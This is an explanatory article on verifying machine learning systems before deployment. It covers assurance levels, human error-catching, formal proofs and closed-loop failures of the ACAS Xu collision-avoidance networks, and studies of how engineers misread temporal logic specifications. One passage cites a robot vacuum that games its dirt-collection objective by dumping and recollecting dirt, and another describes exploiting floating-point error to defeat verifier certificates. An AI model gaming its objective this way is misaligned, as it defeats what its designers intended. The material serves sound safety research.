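# How much verification a machine learning system needs before deployment, and how people read and use the results

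## What verification means for a learned system, and why the required level depends on its use

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Organisations use such programs to read medical images, steer vehicles and write code. Verification means showing that a program does what its makers require. Before a program is deployed, someone has to decide how much verification is enough.

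How much verification a learned system needs depends on its use. When a phone camera takes a blurred picture, the owner deletes it, and when a translation program picks an odd word, hardly anyone notices. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, compare these harmless errors with similar ones in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where nobody can undo the result. The level needed also depends on who reads the evidence, since an engineer, a regulator and a patient may use the same test result to make different decisions.

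### Basic terms

In a hypothetical phone app for people with a peanut allergy, a shopper photographs the ingredient list on a packet, and a learned program shows either a warning or a green tick. The specification is the precise statement of what the app must do. Here, it requires a warning for every ingredient list that contains the word "peanut".

Verification then means showing, by proof, testing or analysis, that the app meets this statement. The developers might photograph 1,000 packets and count the app's wrong answers. Validation means showing that the statement is the right one for the people and the setting concerned. This statement fails validation because some food makers write "groundnut" or "arachis oil", other names for peanut and its oil, and an app that met the statement perfectly would give those packets a green tick.

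The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning developers, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, use it for the repeated checks that a development team runs during training to tune the program. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. A machine learning developer may therefore report good validation results without having consulted any users.

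Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. A safety case is a document that sets out the evidence as an argument, with a main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence under each. For the app, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for adults with a peanut allergy who shop in British supermarkets. One smaller claim would be about the error rate, based on the 1,000 packets. Another would be that those packets resemble the ones on the shelves, based on a record of how the team chose them. A third would probably be that shoppers still read the label themselves, which developers can easily assert without evidence.

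The safety case must also state the operating domain, the range of conditions under which someone has shown how well the system performs. For the app, this might be printed English labels, photographed whole and in good light.

### A verification result is conditional

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gives verification results a fixed form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the app, φ is the operating domain just given and ψ is the rule about the word "peanut". The result does not apply outside φ or guarantee anything beyond ψ.

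A verified system can therefore still do harm in two ways. The assumption may be false, as when a shopper photographs a crumpled packet in a dim corner shop and the app misreads the list. The verification result is still true, but it doesn't cover that photograph. Or the requirement may be wrong, as with the groundnut packets. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it scores best by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

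They add a mixed case, in which a system meets its requirement and does harm only because an assumption has failed. If the shopper's photograph cuts off the bottom half of the ingredient list, the app finds no "peanut" and shows a green tick, as its specification requires.

No one can prove that meeting ψ leads to a desirable result because, as Russell and colleagues note, there is no formal definition of "desirable" to prove it against. Validation therefore depends on judgment and on observing real users. Russell and colleagues also remark that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code, and there is some evidence for this from older technology. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of one of its safety standards, IEC (2022), cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The specification was the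 primary cause in 44 percent of them, against 15 percent for design and implementation. The sample is small and the control systems were conventional, so the percentages should not be applied to learned programs. But they do suggest that a team that spends its whole budget on testing against the specification may miss a major source of failures, which is errors in the specification itself.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

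An engineer can compare conventional software with its written functional specification. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's survey of the field as of the end of 2024. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. If the app has learned from labels in many typefaces, for example, it should cope with a new one that resembles them. The committee warns that some learning algorithms have difficulty with this.

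Training examples also contain coincidental patterns, which a system may learn to rely on. The committee mentions a program that distinguished bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. If most of the peanut products in the app's training set came in yellow packets, the app might learn to associate yellow with peanuts. A test on other packets from the same collection would not reveal this, because they would have the same pattern. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background or other irrelevant details and checking whether the answer changes.

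Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data the system receives after deployment. Learning methods usually minimise the average error, partly by accepting more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may move to a hospital that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas. If the formerly rare cases are common there, its error rate rises even though nobody has changed the program. The committee therefore wants developers to use data that a separate team has collected, and to measure errors separately in each scenario because a single average can hide a bad result for one group of users.

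In the conditional form above, these are mostly problems with φ, because the assumptions become hard to state and some of them can't be checked in advance. A designer can add a detector that stops the system outside its operating domain, but a learned detector makes errors too. Designers can also add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm at inputs unlike anything in training, and estimate its accuracy on novelties they have held back. The estimate is good only if future novelties resemble the known ones, and the National Academies committee says that no one can test this before deployment. So some of the evidence can only come from monitoring the system in use.

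For most learned systems, verification means testing, because proof offers limited help. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, including one for aircraft collision avoidance. But the National Academies committee judged these methods to be orders of magnitude behind the networks currently used for perception. It also judged that scaling them up to large language models in a way that would give meaningful safety guarantees was not feasible.

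The National Academies committee compares the best image classifier it cites, which correctly labeled 97.0 percent of a standard set of photographs, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the 97 percent, from a 2019 paper, counts answers per image, whereas engineers often state a limit like 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, and a wrong label on one image need not lead to an accident. Still, the error rates differ by a factor of more than ten million. The committee did not expect existing learning methods to close that gap alone, and looked to additional safeguards around the learned component, such as radar that still works when the camera fails.

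### Assurance levels

Not every system needs a chance of failure as low as one in a billion. Safety engineers define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a risk tolerable if society accepts it in the given context. An assurance level specifies how much evidence a given use requires and how independent that evidence must be. The best-known general scheme is in IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a device. In one example from the IEC overview, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and this function must achieve SIL 2.

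Each level has a band of permitted failure rates. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* reproduces the bands from the second edition of the standard. There is one set for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Used once a year or less: probability of dangerous failure on each demand | Used more often: dangerous failures per hour |
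|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In the right-hand column, SIL 1 allows at most about one dangerous failure in 11 years of continuous running, and SIL 4 at most about one in 11,000 years. The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as a possible example of SIL 4.

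The required level is simple to calculate for a rarely used function. In King's example, a dangerous condition arises at a plant once in ten years, and the protective function fails on 2 percent of demands, which puts it in the SIL 1 band. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 500 years. If the consequences were so grave that society would accept only one such accident in 50,000 years, the function would have to meet SIL 3, failing on no more than 0.02 percent of demands.

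Engineers can also choose a level without numbers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists what they should consider: how likely the hazard is, how bad the consequence would be, how often and how heavily people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. Carmakers use a related scheme in which the last factor is called controllability, meaning the chance that the driver can still prevent the accident, and aviation has its own levels. In all of these schemes, the same program can need very different evidence depending on its use. A label reader needs almost no evidence if it sorts photographs for a recipe collection. It needs much more if allergic shoppers use it, and more still in a hospital kitchen that feeds unconscious patients through a tube, because those patients cannot check the packet themselves.

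The bands don't fit learned programs well. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many valves. But the IEC overview explains that the levels exist mainly because of systematic failures, which come from faults present in the specification or software from the first day. Errors that a program has learned from its data seem to be of this kind, since the same photograph will generally produce the same wrong answer every time. A higher level guards against systematic faults mostly by requiring stricter methods of development and checking, which engineers devised for written code. The National Academies committee doubts that these methods are enough for learned components. A developer can therefore know exactly which level is required but have no accepted way to show that a learned component has reached it.

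### The person who catches the errors

One common safeguard around a learned component is a person who checks its output. The effect of this person can be put in a formula. If people use a system N times a day, the system errs at a rate e, and the person catches a fraction c of the errors, then the number that get through each day is

N × e × (1 − c).

The residual error rate is the rate of errors that users don't catch. Suppose shoppers use an allergy app 10,000 times a day and it gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 uses, or 10 times a day. If shoppers catch 90 percent of these errors by reading the label, 1 error a day remains. If they catch 40 percent, 6 remain. The app and any test results its developers could publish are the same in both cases.

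The formula can be turned round to find the error rate that the program may have. If no more than one error a day may get through, then e can be at most 1 ÷ (N × (1 − c)):

| Fraction of errors people catch (c) | Highest permissible error rate (e) at 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

The required quality of the program varies a hundredfold in this table only because c varies, and c depends on people and the interface they use.

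For industrial plants, HSE guidance gives 1 in 10 as the typical assumption for the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action when it is needed, even in a well-designed system. This means a c of 0.9, and it puts a typical operator at the edge of the lowest level on the IEC 61508 scale. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring, a 1 in 100 chance of failure may be achievable. Under the guidance, the operator is part of the safety system, and companies should state and verify the operator workload and performance they claim for safety-related alarms.

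A value of 0.9 for c may be too high for many learned systems. The plant operator has an alarm that calls for action, while the shopper who gets a wrong green tick has only a reassuring answer and a long list in small print. She may also be least likely to catch the error on the labels where the app fails, since a blurred or unusual label is hard for both her and the app. A value of c measured over all labels would then be too high, and the developers would have to measure it on the labels the app gets wrong.

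The value of c also changes as the program improves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and a program that is nearly always right may encourage it. Suppose the developers halve the app's error rate to 1 in 2,000, but shoppers come to trust it and catch only 40 percent of errors instead of 90 percent. The number of errors that get through rises from 1 a day to 3. It would take experiments to find out whether people react this strongly. But if the developers assume a value for c in the safety case and never measure it, they could conclude that the new program is safer when more errors are getting through.

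### Who has to read the results

Suppose the developers report that the app was right on 999 of 1,000 packets. To decide whether to release it, they also need to know which packet failed, whether similar packets would fail, and whether more training data or a second safeguard would be the cheaper remedy.

A regulator has to decide whether the evidence is enough for the proposed use, and under what conditions to permit it. To do that, the regulator needs to know how the team chose the 1,000 packets and whether anyone independent repeated the test. The regulator also has to consider the sample size, because an app with a true error rate of 4 in 1,000 would make at most one error in about one in eleven such tests. The reported result therefore does not rule out a rate four times as high. The regulator also helps decide what risk is tolerable, which the National Academies committee describes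 as a matter for dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

The user decides whether to rely on the app's answer about one packet. The National Academies committee recommends that developers disclose their models, data, test methods and continuing performance, so that consumer organisations and testing laboratories can inform users of the risks. This is sensible, but a shopper will not consult a test report. She sees only the green tick, which doesn't show the app's error rate or that it works only on English labels in good light. She uses the tick to decide whether to read the ingredient list or put the packet in her basket.

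## A neural network with formal proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and advises a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. All large commercial aircraft carry one, called TCAS. The next generation, ACAS X, includes a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises only left and right turns. An early prototype of ACAS Xu used neural networks small enough for researchers to prove statements about their behaviour. The prototype has since become a standard example in neural network verification. It is also a good case for judging how much a proof guarantees, because other researchers later showed that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a near collision.

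### From a table to 45 small networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for the certified computers on board an aircraft. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's advice, and together these networks need less than 3 megabytes.

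The system takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the system's own aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It has five possible outputs. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

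The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and calculates a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

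Before the proofs, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues do not consider this enough for the networks. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so untested inputs always remain between the tested ones, and a network may give bad advice on some of them.

### A property in words and in symbols

A proof needs a precise property, which consists of a range of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten of them. The third, in words, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols it is:

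1500 ≤ d ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ a ≤ 0.06, h ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960
⇒ s(clear) > min { s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right) }

Here d is the distance in feet, a is the direction of the intruder in radians from straight ahead, and h is its relative heading, where π (about 3.14) means exactly opposite courses. The variables v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second, and s is the score. The option with the lowest score is chosen, so the second line means that at least one of the turns is preferred to "clear of conflict".

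The formula covers far fewer situations than the sentence does. It applies only to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away when both aircraft are flying at around 670 miles per hour or more. At those speeds they are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn would change the aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The property therefore checks that the advice is sensible in an extreme situation. It doesn't show that the advice comes early enough to prevent a collision, which a reader who saw only the sentence could easily miss.

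### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, looks for an input that violates the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the program shows that none exists, the property is proved.

The network is hard to verify because of how its units work. Each unit adds up values from the previous layer, multiplied by fixed weights, and then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second, and in either state it follows a simple linear equation. If the state of every unit were known, the whole network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could find a violation or show that none exists. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰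 combinations, a 91-digit number, which is too many for any computer to try.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input x, two units and an output y:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an x in that range for which y is at least 0.5. It starts with all values at 0 and raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, it then raises the first unit's output to 0.5. This breaks the ReLU rule, because the unit's input is still 0. Reluplex allows this temporarily, then repairs it by raising the input to 0.5. That forces x to be 0.5 and the second unit's input to be −0.5, which correctly gives an output of 0. All the equations now hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

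A change to the example shows how a proof works. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is that y stays below 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. Reluplex can split the problem into two cases. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 in both cases, the property is proved.

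On the real networks, Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each unit's value, since a unit whose input is certain to be positive needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units tightened the bounds enough that the rest needed no split. This is why the method works on networks with 300 units. It is not guaranteed to work on larger ones, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

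### What the program proved and what failed

Each of the ten properties applies to between 1 and 45 networks, which makes 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on 5.

| Property, in short | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time |
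| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
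| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away, with other speeds and previous advice: "clear" | 1 | Proved |

The two failed properties led to different decisions. Property 2 failed on almost every network, but the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may continue to do so when the intruder is far away. Only someone who understood the system could judge that the property was at fault. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

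The properties are so narrow because broader ones can take much longer to check. Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network to check Property 3. It took 50 hours on a single network for Property 6, which covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly all speeds. Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and Reluplex did not finish checking it, so an engineer who wants a broader guarantee may get no answer.

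### From single advisories to whole flights

All ten properties concern a single run of a network, which takes in measurements and gives one piece of advice. Researchers call checking such properties open-loop verification. In flight, the aircraft turns, the measurements change, and a second later the system gives new advice, perhaps from a different one of the 45 networks. Only a closed-loop analysis, which includes this whole cycle, can show whether the aircraft avoid each other.

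Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did such an analysis under assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. An encounter counted as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

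The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They divided all unsafe situations into 1,267,200 small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advice and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier situation was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active. If an unbroken path led from that distance to a collision, the system was unsafe. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. They then replayed any collision with the original networks, without rounding, to confirm it.

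The search usually found a confirmed collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, and the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, which was too late. A longer range might fix this. Bak and Tran found another encounter more worrying because the two aircraft would have missed each other without the system. A faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

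Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. The rounded version of the system was safe in all 3.7 million cases that the proof required when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flew at any speed up to 1,200. Below this range, they found a collision in the original system with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. The proof also doesn't apply to the original networks, because rounding changes their inputs. Designers could build the rounding into the aircraft's software so that the proof applies to the deployed system. The system would then behave like a large lookup table again and perform slightly worse.

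Bak and Tran also compared their method with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch had 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions. A team that ran only one of these batches would probably have concluded that the system was safe in these encounters.

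Bak and Tran searched for any possible collision, however rare, while the original simulations drew encounters from realistic flight patterns and estimated how often collisions would happen. A certifier would need both kinds of evidence. The simulations measured the change in overall risk, which can fall even if the system causes a few collisions that would not otherwise have occurred. The closed-loop search finds those collisions but doesn't measure how common they are, so its results don't show that aircraft would be safer without the system.

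### Rounding errors in the proof itself

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each step. These rounding errors can add up over the millions of operations in a network. If two options score almost equally, the errors can change the network's decision.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results. They used networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and a verifier that checks whether any slight change to an image could alter its classification. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it as safe from such changes. They then used the verifier to find the altered version closest to being misclassified, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002,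 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the network misclassified it. The final image was still within the range that the verifier had certified as safe.

This worked in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate depended on the software routine that ran the network. For the same network, it worked in 32 of 64 cases with one fast routine for graphics processors and in only 8 of 64 with another. A proof that holds on the computer where engineers checked it may thus fail on the one where the network runs.

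Jia and Rinard had darkened their images, which could make their examples seem artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images, found by a different attack. Neither paper attacked ACAS Xu, but Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error at regular intervals and recalculates its equations if the error grows too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

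Rounding matters more when an attacker can choose the inputs and search for the rare image where it changes the answer. Two aircraft would have to meet at such a point by chance. For most ACAS Xu encounters, rounding is probably a much smaller problem than the missing flight dynamics.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding errors by verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than necessary, because nobody has shown how large this safety margin would have to be. A verifier can instead calculate upper and lower limits for every rounded result, but the limits are valid only for a particular way of running the network. Engineers can also restrict the network to coarse values so that rounding errors disappear. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem because it only runs the networks and does not analyze their internal equations.

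### The state of network verification

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems and ranks seven programs. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The problems still included 186 checks of ACAS Xu. Some of these originally took days or never finished, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

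Many of the properties require robustness, meaning that small changes to an input must not change the answer. Others are closer to engineering requirements. For example, a network that plans the operation of a power grid must stay close enough to physical limits, and a controller must keep a small drone stable. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and these estimates must move in the right direction as the measurements change.

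The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The upper figure is a misleading measure of progress, because the largest network was an image classifier whose easiest properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Another set had networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which left a much smaller space to search. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, were image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The team that supplied them made them small on purpose, and they classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

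Verifiers also contain bugs, and the competition tests for them. Every property in one set is false, with a well-hidden counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof there is probably faulty. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding errors.

The competition continued in 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that it aims to compare objectively how fast the programs are and what sizes they can handle. It still tests open-loop properties. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate competition for closed-loop behaviour, the kind of question Bak and Tran asked about ACAS Xu.

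These advances have not overturned the National Academies committee's judgement that such methods cannot give meaningful guarantees for large language models. The committee based its view of the field on the 2023 competition, but two of the main image problems in the 2025 competition still came from 2022. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the difference in size. Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the 2025 competition.

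Besides size, another problem is that a property needs a precise range of inputs and a precise requirement, and both are hard to write for a program that produces text. The 2025 competition had one set of problems about chatbots, including recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classified the list. The verifiers examined only the small network. If the language model turned an unusual wording into numbers outside the verified range, the proof would not cover it. The committee sees the same difficulty with images, since a change in the weather is not a set of small changes to pixels. It thinks using a second network to generate realistic variations is promising, and the competition already includes a simple version of this with slanted handwritten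 digits.

The committee wants research into new approaches as well as larger-scale versions of the existing ones. Dolcetti and colleagues are more hopeful about the existing methods and argue that the effort required should not deter developers, because a proof has to be done only once unless the model changes. They also suggest splitting a model into independent parts and verifying each separately. That may help with small networks that stay fixed for years, but nobody has demonstrated it for a large language model, and developers update those often. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. NNV, a program from Vanderbilt University that took part in 2025, includes a method that works better on large networks but shows only that a property holds with a certain probability.

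### What "verified" can mean for ACAS Xu

To an engineer, "verified" can mean that a specific network satisfies a specific formula over a stated range of inputs, provided that rounding errors don't matter. A claim of verification should name the version of the network, because retraining changes the parameters and the proof has to be repeated. It should also name the verifier and the software that will run the network on the aircraft. Counterexamples may be more useful to the engineer than proofs, since each is an exact input that can be used in the next round of training and testing.

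A certifier, who decides whether the system may fly, should not take the word to mean that the system avoids collisions. The ten properties together don't prove this, and Bak and Tran showed that the prototype doesn't always avoid them, even under ideal conditions. A fair summary for the certifier would report all 171 checks, including the 41 without a proof, and explain who decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. It would list the closed-loop results separately, with the speeds for which they hold.

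The pilot of an unmanned aircraft sits on the ground and sees only the advice. If the manual called the system "formally verified", the pilot might reasonably expect every turn it advises to be safe, and would have less reason to question a turn back towards a faster aircraft. None of the proofs supports that expectation. It would be more useful to warn the pilot plainly that this prototype's advice can come too late or be wrong, especially when the pilot's own aircraft is slow and the other is fast.

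## Engineers reading specifications, warnings and test results

When property 2 of ACAS Xu failed on almost every network, someone had to understand the formula well enough to see that the formula, not the networks, was at fault. Most verification results require similar understanding. A specification, warning or test score improves a system only if an engineer understands it and acts on it, and studies have found that each of these steps often fails.

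### Judging whether a specification is right

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. Such a rule might require a robot to stay two squares away from an opponent at every step and to reach a flag within 30 steps. Researchers often call these rules interpretable, meaning that people can read them and predict what the robot will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

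Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods (the mathematical techniques behind verification). The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting close to the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting map and a set of rules. For each one, their validation task was to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether no plan could obey them, or whether some permitted plan would lose.

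The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards that answer, giving it more often than not even when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan makes the rules invalid.

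Participants saw the rules in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. They preferred the English version, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

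The task was new to everyone, so engineers who know their own system might do better. But the rules had at most 49 symbols, and most real robots would need longer ones.

The preference for English also shows why ratings are weak evidence of understanding. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for existing programs. Seventeen graduate students rated its specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it should do. The students may have been right, but the study did not test whether they could spot a wrong specification.

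### How people misread a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a simpler relative of STL that describes a sequence of steps. It has four main operators: G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "in the next step", and U means "until". Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, use the requirement that a blue light turns on exactly once, for a single step. A tempting translation is:

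F(blue and X(G(not blue)))

In words, at some step the light is on, and from the next step onwards it is always off. Now suppose the light is off, on, off, on, and then off forever. At the fourth step the light is on and never comes on again, so the formula accepts this sequence even though the light came on twice. The mistake is that F can pick any step, and the formula places no restriction on the steps before it. The correct version adds one:

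(not blue) U (blue and X(G(not blue)))

Here the light must stay off until the step when it comes on for the last time, which rules out the earlier flash. If the light represented a dose from an infusion pump, a verifier using the first formula could approve a pump that gave the dose twice.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports this mistake and many others in surveys of students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the three survey rounds that followed an exploratory first round.

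| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was about twice as hard as reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Without it, a rule such as "if the door is open, the motor is off" applies only to the first step. Some answers were wrong only because the English was ambiguous. For example, several students who were asked to express that a light "will turn on" required it to be off first. That is a reasonable reading, and Greenman and colleagues put these answers in a separate category.

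Students often misunderstood the word "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". In linear temporal logic (LTL), this requires that the homework eventually gets done, so a child who never does it breaks the rule even if they never get a cookie. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, missed this requirement when translating similar formulas.

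*Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of exercises submitted by novices, found that about 7 percent of the formulas submitted in simpler logics were too permissive, compared with about 15 percent in temporal logic and in logic with "for all" and "there exists". A formula that is too strict usually produces a counterexample, as property 2 did, and an engineer then investigates. Formulas that are too permissive are especially dangerous because they produce a proof instead, so nothing draws attention to the error.

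### Whether training or better notation solves the problem

More training may not be enough to prevent these readers' errors. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer errors than students but still got more than a quarter of the written formulas wrong. Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments with a different specification language, in which years of experience predicted correct reading better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the symbols but not interpret them correctly.

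*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory as Siu's study, tested a teaching method called active learning. In a similar game, 55 adults judged whether sets of rules were valid. Two groups had to draw routes before answering, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". For one of these groups, the software also checked that each route obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing routes.

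| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because each group had only 13 to 15 members after Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up. The training lasted one session, and a longer course might help. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the 45 percent in the earlier study, because there were only two possible answers here and guessing would have scored 50 percent.

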